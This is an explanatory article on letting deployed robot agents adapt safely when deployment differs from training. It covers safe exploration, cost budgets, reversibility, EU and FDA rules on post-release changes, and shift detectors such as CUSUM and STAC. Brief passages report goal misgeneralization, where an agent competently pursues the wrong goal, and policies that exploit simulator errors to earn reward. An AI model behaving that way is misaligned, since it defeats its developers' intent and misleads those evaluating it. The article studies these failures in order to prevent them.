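# Safe adaptation of deployed AI agents when training and deployment differ

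## What changes after deployment and why trial and error is costly

An AI agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Developers train it in one set of conditions, often in a simulator, and then deploy it in another. Safe adaptation is the problem of letting the agent adjust its behaviour to the new conditions while keeping harm within bounds. This is hard because the agent can often learn what works there only by trying it, and a robot's failed attempt on a real pavement can injure a passer-by or wreck the robot.

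For example, a four-legged delivery robot trained on dry ground with little on its back might come to a stretch of ice while carrying a heavy parcel. It can walk normally, take short steps, crouch, or stop. Normal walking was the best choice throughout training but may now cause a fall. Short steps might keep the robot upright. Crouching lowers its centre of mass but puts more strain on the leg motors, which already carry the parcel. Stopping is usually safe, but not halfway across a road. These are four candidate strategies, each a complete way of behaving that the robot could use for the same delivery. Each use of a strategy on the real ice is a trial with real consequences.

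### The robot as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next: joint angles, speed, tilt, the parcel's weight and position, the grip of the surface. An *action* is a command to the leg joints. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. The reward might, for example, increase for keeping to the commanded speed and decrease for collisions. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and an *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. In *Beyond Robustness*, Chang, Nai and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with a load that could slide on its back. The policy issued 50 actions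 a second. An episode lasted at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 actions, and ended early if the robot or the load fell.

In symbols, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. The word "Markov" records an assumption: once the present state and action are known, nothing earlier helps to predict the next state. A policy π maps states to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

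J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over many runs and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A real robot never observes the full state. For example, no sensor directly measures how slippery a pavement is. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a sensor model O(z | s), which gives the observation z that the robot receives when the true state is s. The policy then acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states, or in practice on a compact summary of sensor readings.

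### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent encounters in training and those it encounters in use. It can come from a change in P, O or R, or in the mix of states the agent visits.

Ice changes the dynamics, P. The same joint command from the same posture now sends a foot sideways, and the parcel shifts the centre of mass, so corrections that worked in training are too strong or too weak.

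The observations can change while the ground stays the same. When low sun glares off wet pavement or snow settles on the lens, the camera produces images unlike any in training, even though the feet have perfect grip. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many simulators add sensor noise with a fixed Gaussian distribution, whereas real noise varies with motion, temperature, lighting and the surface in view. Changing the gait does not fix this, and a successful trial of short steps does not show that the camera works.

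The goal, R, can also change. If a customer who used to want speed now sends glassware, a jolting run that would have scored well in training counts as a failure. In a subtler case, people's wishes stay the same but the agent has learned a different goal. Suppose every delivery in training ended at a door under a lamp. A policy that heads for lamps and a policy that heads for the right door earn identical rewards until the robot reaches a street where the lamps are elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, avoiding every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. This might be more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a robot that walks well can get into more serious trouble than one that soon falls over.

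Even if P, O and R stay the same, an agent's own behaviour can carry it into new states. For example, a skid can leave the robot tilted with a leg splayed, a posture it never encountered in training. A loose load can make this worse. Chang and colleagues describe a loop in which the body's tilt sets the load rolling, which shifts the centre of mass and disturbs the body again. Simulators can conceal this problem because they begin episodes by placing objects at exact positions and speeds, which nobody can do on a street. The problem is especially relevant to adaptation because changing strategy changes the agent's behaviour. A crouch that works from a standing start may fail when the robot drops into it mid-skid.

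### The reality gap

Developers who train in a simulator can count on some shift before the robot leaves the building. The reality gap is the difference between a simulator and the physical world it stands for. Aljalbout and colleagues measure its dynamics part as

G_dyn = E[ D( P_sim(· | s, a), P_real(· | s, a) ) ],

where D is any measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and the average runs over the states and actions that occur in the real world. The perception part has the same form with O in place of P. The causes are mundane. Friction varies with sliding speed, and a foot may stick, slip and lift within moments, yet simulators reduce contact to points and simplified friction rules to save computing time. They rarely model batteries at all, although a battery's voltage sags under load and cuts the torque that the motors can deliver. A policy can even earn high reward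 in simulation by exploiting such errors, and then fail on hardware.

The gap is averaged over the states the robot actually visits, so its size depends on where the robot goes. A simulator may be accurate on dry pavement but inaccurate in a skid, and its measured gap will stay small as long as the robot does not skid.

The performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, is the absolute difference between a policy's return in the simulator and its return in the real world. Developers can shrink it without making the simulator more accurate by training a policy that tolerates the differences between the two environments. A small gap does not mean the policy is good, however. A robot that always stands still earns the same poor return in both environments, so its gap is roughly zero.

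### Exploration when mistakes are permanent

An agent learning by trial and error must repeatedly choose between exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and exploration, which means trying something else to learn from it. A robot that only exploits would keep walking normally on ice, because that has always scored best, and would never discover that short steps keep it from slipping.

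Textbook methods settle the choice crudely. Epsilon-greedy exploration takes a random action with some small probability and the action that looks best the rest of the time. R-max treats whatever the agent has rarely tried as if it were excellent, so the agent seeks it out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that neither method is designed to avoid danger, and that a coherent exploration plan followed over a longer period could do more harm than random actions. That warning applies to the robot, because trying the crouch means following a coherent plan for a whole delivery.

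Theoretical guarantees for trial-and-error learning usually depend on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. A typical theorem shows that average *regret* per step shrinks towards zero, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent collects while learning and the reward the best policy would have collected. Early mistakes have less and less effect on this average, provided that the agent can carry on after them. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, identify this condition as ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other, or informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most physical systems fail the condition because they would break before they had explored much. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, find that learning theory usually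 satisfies it by assuming either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh in every episode. A fallen robot does start afresh in a simulator, but on the street somebody has to collect it, and the fall may have destroyed it.

Averages can hide this permanence. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better because it averages about 89 points per trip (0.99 × 90), compared with 80 for the safe route.

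But that average is for many new robots making one trip each. A single robot that always goes through the crowd has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. A destroyed robot earns nothing afterwards, so the same figures imply that the crowd route's expected total is lower than the safe route's from the 23rd trip onwards. Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" in a related sense, for reward processes in which the average along one endless run equals the average over many runs, which is not true of the crowd route.

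People learning to handle dangerous machines tend to practice where mistakes do little harm. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, a driver who wants to get good at driving on snow first drives slowly to a wide open space before pushing the limits. A novice flying a model helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely if it is shut down. For an agent to learn with similar caution, its developers have to specify what counts as safe, and these constraints take several forms.

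### The risk of leaving the policy alone

A policy that never changes can also fail, as experiments in *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025) show. They used a controller that plans the forces at a four-legged robot's feet within limits set by the friction coefficient. One version assumed a constant coefficient, and the other estimated it in real time from camera images. On simulated ice, the robot lost its balance and fell within 3 seconds with the constant version but stayed up with the estimating version. On an indoor track with a patch of whiteboard covered in cooking oil, a real robot slipped and failed on the patch with the constant version, while the estimating version stabilized it. The constant version fails on slippery ground because a controller that overestimates friction demands sideways forces that the ground cannot supply. A single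 track is thin evidence about how often this happens.

So keeping the old policy can also cause harm, and it makes sense to compare that risk with the risk of a trial. Sometimes the agent can avoid the trial altogether. The robot that stayed upright got the missing number from its camera, so it did not have to try one gait after another until one worked.

### One robust policy or several strategies

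One response to shift is to train a single policy that copes with many conditions. The usual method is domain randomization, which varies friction, masses, motor strength and delays over broad ranges in simulated training, in the hope that real conditions will fall within those ranges. Chang and colleagues, for example, varied friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.25 and loads from almost nothing to 8 kg. The other response is to prepare several strategies, each suited to different conditions, and choose among them after release. A robust policy has the large advantage of needing no trials after release, but it has to compromise between conditions. A set of strategies can avoid much of that compromise, but choosing among them requires evidence about which one fits, and a robot may fall while gathering it. The set also helps only if it contains a strategy that works.

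*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports measurements of this compromise for a humanoid robot. The typical error in forward speed was lowest with moderate randomization, at 0.201 m/s. It rose to 0.265 m/s with very wide ranges, which can teach a policy to move conservatively, and to 0.345 m/s with narrow ranges. The width of the ranges hardly affected errors in sideways speed or turning.

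Training over a wide range of conditions also doesn't guarantee good performance everywhere within that range. Chang and colleagues compared a policy trained for robustness alone with one that also estimated the load's mass, friction, position and velocity from the robot's joint and motion sensors. When a slippery 7 kg box appeared on top of a standing robot in simulation, the robot's sideways tilt failed to settle under the robust policy, even though that policy had trained with loads up to 8 kg. The estimating policy steadied the robot, but it had no clear advantage on slopes. In the rough-terrain test, the robust policy did not fall, but another variant did, which had load information in training but no estimator.

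The case for adapting is stronger outside the range. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a learned dynamics model to the conditions the robot meets and uses that model in training the policy. It reports competitive results for a two-legged robot carrying 80% of its weight and on an oiled floor. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) takes a middle way between a single fixed policy and a choice among several. It pairs a base policy with an adaptation module, both trained wholly in simulation, and runs them on a four-legged robot over sand, pebbles, stairs and slippery ground with no further training.

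### How the two problems got their names

As the 2012 work on ergodicity shows, engineers and machine-learning researchers worked on safe exploration well before it became a heading in AI safety in June 2016. That month, Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. The paper listed five research problems about accidents. Two of them concern systems that do harm because of what or how they learned, even though their designers specified the right objective. One of the two, safe exploration, is the problem of keeping exploratory actions from having consequences that outweigh what the agent learns. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that may experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

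Amodei and colleagues described distributional shift as a difference between the training distribution, p₀, and the deployment distribution, p*. They wanted a system that often performs well on p* and also recognizes when it performs badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. They worried most about silent failure. For example, speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones, yet often remain highly confident in their output. This framework is an awkward fit for a changed goal because it starts from a correct objective, and in goal misgeneralization the agent can pursue a different objective even when the written one is correct.

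*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the earlier definitions with real cases to find what they leave out. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) mathematically links particular causes of shift to particular safety problems, where earlier work had mostly drawn an informal analogy. Robotics research had addressed the two problems together by 2017. According to *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017), research on moving a policy from one environment to another had concentrated on needing few samples in the new environment, and had not investigated what can go wrong when the policy first runs there, before it adapts.

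## Deciding what an adapting agent may try

Before the robot tries short steps or a crouch on the ice, its developers have to decide what counts as harm, how to measure it, and over what period to limit it. These choices matter because a policy can satisfy one reasonable-looking limit while badly violating another.

### Measuring harm

For a delivery robot, harm could mean a fall, a broken parcel, a worn motor or an injured pedestrian. Developers can limit only what they can measure, so they usually pick stand-ins such as tilt, motor temperature or distance to the nearest person. Every stand-in misses some kinds of harm; a count of falls, for example, would not include a cyclist who swerves into traffic to avoid the robot.

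*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints from implicit ones. An explicit constraint, such as a cap on motor torque, has a formula that a computer can check. A constraint is implicit when the system is too complex for an accurate formula, so the agent has to learn a function that predicts whether an action is acceptable. "Do not slip" is implicit because it depends on the ground, and a function trained to predict slipping on dry pavement may be wrong on ice, where slipping is more likely.

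The usual mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a cost function c(s, a), which gives the harm from taking action a in state s, and a cost budget d. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep within the budget:

maximize J(π) subject to E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T) ] ≤ d,

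where T is the last step of the episode. Because cost and reward are separate, developers do not have to decide in advance how many deliveries a broken window is worth. Many algorithms do combine the two while solving the problem, by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward and adjusting λ until the policy meets the budget.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) assume in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that costs are never negative. This is a sensible rule for developers too, since negative costs would let an agent offset harm with good behaviour. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later.

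Many versions of the framework discount later costs as well as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and 50 actions a second, a fall at the end of a 20-second run would count about 1/23,000 as much as a fall at the start. The formula above leaves out the discount, which is usually safer when episodes have a fixed end.

### Four forms of limit

The table compares a cost budget on the average episode with three other ways to limit harm. In the table, S_k is the safety score of trial k, h is the safety limit, F is a set of forbidden states, and δ and Δ are small probabilities that the developers choose.

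| Limit | In symbols | A case it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | E[ Σ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d | Motor wear, which builds up slowly and which the operator pays for on average |
| Safety limit on every trial, with a stated probability | P( S_k ≥ h for every k from 1 to n ) ≥ 1 − δ | Fragile cargo, which a single rough trial can break |
| Forbidden states | s_t is outside F at every step t | A traffic lane that the robot must never enter |
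| Lifetime chance of catastrophe | P( a catastrophe in any of N runs ) ≤ Δ | Serious injury to a person, or the loss of the robot |

An agent can keep its average damage within a limit and still do great harm in single episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one point and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, doing exactly 5 units of damage every time. If only the average must stay at or below 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step is also optimal and earns the same average reward. At that probability, though, about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in six reach 10 or more.

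Whether it is enough to limit the average cost depends on the harm. An operator with many robots can tolerate uneven motor wear, but some limits must hold on every run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. A car that needs 90% of the battery on average, but sometimes 110%, will sometimes strand its driver. For such cases, Wachi and colleagues describe a stricter constraint, under which the total cost must stay within the budget with probability 1.

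An expected-cost budget puts some limit on rare disasters. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 units and the budget is 1 unit per episode, the chance of catastrophe can be at most 1 in 1,000 per episode, since a higher chance would exceed the budget by itself. Developers can therefore control a rare harm by limiting average cost if they assign the harm a high enough cost, but choosing that cost correctly is difficult.

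A safety limit on every trial avoids this averaging, but a guarantee that each trial is safe with 95% probability is much weaker than a guarantee that all 20 trials are safe with 95% probability. If the trials are independent, the weaker guarantee leaves only a 36% chance that all 20 are safe. Neither guarantee restricts how bad a violation can be. To apply a safety limit before a trial, the agent has to predict the safety score of a strategy it has not tried. Some methods do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

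Forbidden states are the simplest limit to explain to a robot's owner, but an absolute ban may be impossible to meet. For a robot on ice beside a road, every action might carry some chance of sliding into the traffic lane. Developers can instead require that the chance of entering the lane during an episode stays below ξ. According to Wachi and colleagues, this version is hard to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of steps in forbidden states instead. Keeping that number below ξ also keeps the chance below ξ, because the chance of at least one forbidden step can never exceed the expected number of them.

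But the substitute can be overcautious. Suppose a robot that slides into the lane always spends 10 steps there. A limit of 0.01 expected steps then allows only a 0.1% chance of entering, although the developers meant to allow 1%. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on probability, but the two limits are not equivalent.

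### How small risks add up

Suppose each trial carries a 1% chance of serious harm, like each trip through the crowd in the earlier delivery example. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n trials is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 10 trials, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A limit that sounds strict for one trial can therefore be very loose for a robot that adapts every day.

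Independence makes a large difference. Suppose instead that one robot in 100 has a loose joint that makes it fall whenever it crouches, and the others never fall. A robot picked at random still has a 1% chance of falling on its first crouch, but its chance of falling at least once in 100 crouches is also 1%. Real trials probably lie between these cases, because the same patch of ice or worn part can affect many of them.

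Developers can turn a lifetime risk limit Δ into a limit p for each of N trials by setting p = Δ/N. For a lifetime limit of 1% and 1,000 trials, each trial may carry a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the trials are independent, the exact limit is p = 1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/N), which is very slightly larger. Setting p = Δ/N keeps the lifetime risk within Δ even when the trials are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

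The shares need not be equal. If nobody knows how many trials there will be, trial k can receive the share 6Δ/(π²k²). These shares never add up to more than Δ, however long the robot runs. With Δ at 1%, the first trial may carry a risk of about 0.6% and the tenth about 0.006%. Because the allowed risk shrinks so quickly, this schedule is poorly suited to a robot that keeps meeting new conditions, though it suits one that experiments mainly when conditions first change.

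Ordinary deliveries also count toward the lifetime risk limit. If normal walking is expected to account for 0.8 percentage points of a 1% limit, 0.2 points remain for experiments, or 0.01 points for each of 20 trials. Fleet size matters too, because an operator of 1,000 robots that each have a 1% lifetime chance of catastrophe should expect about ten catastrophes. Developers can hardly confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000 by running trials on the street, so they have to rely partly on models and physical precautions.

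### A safe result and a safe learning process

Many methods for constrained problems aim for a final policy that meets the limit, but Mestres and colleagues note that they generally do not guarantee that the policies tried during learning meet it too. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a robot can fall 1,000 times while learning to walk without hurting anyone. An agent that adapts after release, however, tries its unfinished policies in the real world, where failures can hurt people.

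*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the cost budget to each episode of a new task separately. The expected cost of every episode must stay within the budget, including the first, when the agent knows least. The agent cannot make up for high costs in early episodes with low costs in later ones, although a single run of an episode can still exceed the budget because the limit is on the average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses stricter problems, in which the agent must satisfy its constraints with probability 1 even during training.

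Mestres and colleagues offer a safety guarantee that covers the whole learning process. Each update moves the policy in the direction that most improves its performance, but the estimated risk may rise by only part of the margin left below the limit. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy's risk exceeds the limit by at most an error term. Running more episodes per update shrinks this error but doesn't remove any bias in the agent's estimates. The guarantee also weakens with every update. If each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it, the guarantee holds over 1,000 updates with a probability of at least 90%.

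To keep the sampling error in a collision probability to one percentage point at that level of confidence, the formula requires roughly 200,000 episodes per update, and a separate condition on the direction of the update will usually require more. A policy that exactly meets a 5% limit on collisions would collide in about 10,000 of those episodes. So a learning process can be "safe throughout" in this sense and still be unacceptable on a pavement. Mestres and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, and they acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

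### What makes a trial reversible

A trial is reversible if the agent can return to a safe state afterwards without having done lasting harm. This requires a way back that the agent knows and can still follow if the trial goes wrong. Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method, included in Wachi and colleagues' survey, requires the agent to remain able to return to its initial safe state.

Whether a strategy is reversible depends partly on where the robot tries it. Trying short steps on a level, empty forecourt is reversible if the robot can drop gently into a sitting position when it slips. On an icy ramp that leads down to a road, the same gait may take the robot somewhere it cannot climb back from. A developer can restore the previous day's policy in seconds, but doing so does not undo physical harm such as a damaged parcel or a broken wrist.

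Plaut and colleagues use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why an agent cannot simply learn which trials are irreversible. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without extra help, such as prior knowledge or a mentor who knows the right action.

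Developers can make every trial reversible by running it in simulation. This also avoids the expensive resets, hardware failures and injuries that *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the hazards of trial and error on physical robots. But because simulations differ from the real world (the "reality gap"), they are better for ruling strategies out than for proving them safe.

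Staged release leaves the risk of each trial unchanged but reduces the number of trials before someone notices a problem. Suppose a robot falls 20% of the times it crouches on real ice. If 100 robots try it at once, the operator should expect 20 falls. If the robots try it one at a time and the operator stops the trials after the first fall, only one robot falls. Staged release works only when the harm shows up quickly. Crouching might crack a leg joint after a month, and by then the whole fleet may be doing it.

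Restricting permissions limits the harm each trial can do. The operator might allow a new gait only at walking pace, with no parcel, and away from roads. But the robot then learns less from each trial, since a gait that works slowly and unloaded may fail at full speed with 8 kg on its back. It makes sense to loosen one restriction at a time and treat each loosening as a new trial with its own risk.

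### What the law permits after release

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

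So a provider could probably submit several gaits and the rule for switching between them for assessment together, then let the system switch after release without a new approval. A gait that the system develops after release would probably not qualify unless the provider had specified such changes beforehand. Article 43(4) sets no numerical limit on risk.

Article 15(4) sets a design requirement for high-risk systems that keep learning. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. The article does not itself permit any change without a new assessment.

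The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 15 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under Annex I. The regulation replaced only paragraph 3 of Article 43 and did not postpone the section containing that article, so Article 43 still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. It may have little effect before the later dates, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed.

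A delivery robot may fall outside both articles. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not directly apply. It also requires the Commission to add matching safety requirements to machinery law that take effect by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 15, but the regulation does not list Article 43 among the provisions to carry over. A robot maker therefore cannot assume that the exception for pre-determined changes will apply.

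The regulation also provides for trials before release. By 2 August 2027, member states must have at least one regulatory sandbox running, in which developers test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Member states may also allow real-world testing, outside a sandbox, of AI in machinery.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable scheme for medical devices. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers software functions that use AI. According to FDA slides on the December 2024 edition, a plan contains a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for making and checking them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing application. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can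 make the changes it covers without a new application for each one, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Other modifications can still require a new submission. The plans are optional, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

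## Detecting that the world differs from training

A limit on trials does little good if the robot starts them at the wrong moments. On ice, it has to detect within a second or two that normal walking no longer works. On dry pavement, it should keep its policy unchanged, because every needless trial uses up part of the allowed risk. A *runtime monitor* is a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The quantity it tracks determines which shifts it can detect.

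### Four triggers for adaptation

The most direct trigger is a fall in measured performance, such as lower speed, more stumbles or less reward. It can catch any shift that lowers the score, whether from ice, a dirty lens or an awkward posture. But it works only after things have started to go wrong, and only if the score reflects what people want. A score that counts only speed would not fall when the customer switches to glassware. Often there is no score. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody supplies the right answers, which can take days or weeks.

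A monitor can instead look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing current images and sensor readings with those from training. This catches snow on the lens and postures that never occurred in training, possibly before the robot does anything wrong. It can miss clear ice that looks like wet pavement, and it raises false alarms about harmless novelties such as a repainted shop. Inputs sometimes reveal a change in dynamics indirectly, though this is harder to infer when the environment or the policy is random. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) notes that if neither is random, an agent that starts reaching new states under an unchanged policy has probably met new dynamics.

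Errors in predicting what happens next are a better sign of changed dynamics. Some agents learn a *world model*, which predicts the next observation, and often the reward, from the current situation and the chosen action. On ice, the model may predict that a foot will grip, but the foot slides. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) tracks errors in predicted observations and rewards, and treats an abnormal value of either as a change. This can also detect camera faults and, if the agent still receives rewards, a changed goal. The method assumes that the policy is unreliable where the world model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data. But the policy can also be wrong where the model predicts well. A robot that has learned to head for lamps instead of the right door may perfectly predict its route to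 the wrong door.

The last trigger is disagreement between several models trained for the same job. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to disagree elsewhere, so disagreement can reveal unfamiliar inputs and states before the robot acts. This method misses any shift on which all the models make the same mistake, which is a real danger when they share training data. Leong found that comparing two safety classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, raised an alarm on only 1 of 50 inputs when both already judged the content harmful. Both classifiers were right in that case, but they would have disagreed just as little if they had made the same mistake.

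A changed goal is the hardest shift for all four. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a grid-world example in which the penalty for hitting an obstacle drops from 10 points to 1, while the penalty for each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. The grid looks and works as before, so an agent can detect the change only from its rewards. A delivery robot that receives no rewards after release would need someone to tell it that its goal had changed.

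### Adding up evidence over time

One odd reading is weak evidence that conditions have changed, since robots stumble on dry ground too. Suppose a monitor judges each decision separately and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A robot that makes 10 decisions a second will have a false alarm about every 100 seconds, or 36 an hour. If the robot meets ice once an hour and the monitor always catches it, 36 of every 37 alarms are still false. If every alarm starts a trial, a lifetime allowance of 1,000 trials runs out after about 27 hours.

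A sequential test does better by accumulating evidence from many readings. The standard one is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. One version keeps a running total S and updates it after each reading:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h.

Here z_t is the latest prediction error, measured in standard deviations above its usual average. A small slack k is subtracted at each step so that ordinary noise does not build up. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise a long quiet spell would delay the next alarm.

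*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) uses k = 0.5 and h = 8. With these values, suppose the robot's readings on dry ground are 0.3, −0.8, 1.1 and −0.2. The total stays at 0 for two readings, rises to 0.6 and drops back to 0. Then the robot steps onto ice, and the readings become 2.1, 3.0, 1.8, 2.6 and 2.9. The total climbs to 1.6, 4.1, 5.4, 7.5 and 9.9. It passes h on the fifth reading, so the alarm comes half a second after the change. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a test of single readings with a 0.1% false-alarm rate needs a reading of about 3.1, so none of these five would have set it off.

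A higher threshold h means fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a signal's average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, too little to see by eye. CUSUM detects the change 60 readings later with a threshold of 2, but raises a false alarm at reading 112 with a threshold of 1.

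They also give a formula for the trade. To keep the false-alarm rate per reading below α, set h = |log α|. The average delay is then roughly

|log α| / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the readings after the change differ from those before it. For normally distributed readings whose average rises by one standard deviation, D is 0.5 and the matching slack is 0.5. At 10 readings a second, this gives:

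| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms, at least | Average delay, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 8 | 5 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| 12 | 4.5 hours | 2.4 seconds |
| 16 | 10 days | 3.2 seconds |

Each extra 0.8 seconds of delay makes false alarms about 55 times rarer, which is worthwhile unless the robot falls in that time. A shift half as large takes four times as long to detect, even if the developers retune the test for it. If they leave the slack at 0.5, the test largely misses lasting rises of less than half a standard deviation.

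These figures assume that readings are independent and come from a known distribution. Real readings can violate both assumptions. One stumble can raise several errors in a row, and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes that CUSUM's assumption of stationary or known noise breaks down in urban driving. Developers therefore often set thresholds from recorded runs rather than from the formula.

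Yang's agent is still learning, so its prediction errors change even when the world does not. To account for this, Yang compares each error with a moving window of 100 recent ones. In three runs with a simulated two-legged walker, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no earlier false alarm. The test took one reading every 100 frames, so the delay was about 2 to 10 readings. But a moving baseline also adjusts to slow harm, so a joint that wears out over months might never trigger an alarm. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

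### Monitoring a robot's changing plans

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents STAC, a detector that checks whether a robot policy's successive plans are consistent. The robots plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If the policy is reliable, the overlapping parts should mostly match. At each step, STAC samples many possible plans, measures how much they differ from the previous step's plans where the two overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. It compares distributions of plans because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and two single samples could differ for that reason alone.

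Unlike CUSUM's total, STAC's sum never resets, so it grows even in successful runs. This works because each run has a maximum length. Agia set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the final sums from successful runs. For new successful runs under the same conditions, this limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5% over the whole run, which is far stricter than 5% per decision. The limit does not apply to unfamiliar conditions, and the method has no similar guarantee for detecting failures.

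In a simulated task where two robots close a box, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 94% of successful runs. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that measure how similar inputs are to familiar ones raised an alarm on every one of those successes, while STAC raised no alarm on 93% of them. The unfamiliar sizes were a real shift, but the policy didn't need to adapt in the runs where it succeeded.

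STAC misses failures in which the policy confidently does the wrong thing, because the policy's plans stay consistent. In tests dominated by such failures, it caught only 44% of failures. Agia therefore added a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to judge from video whether the robot was making progress. Together, STAC and this model caught 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-positive rate.

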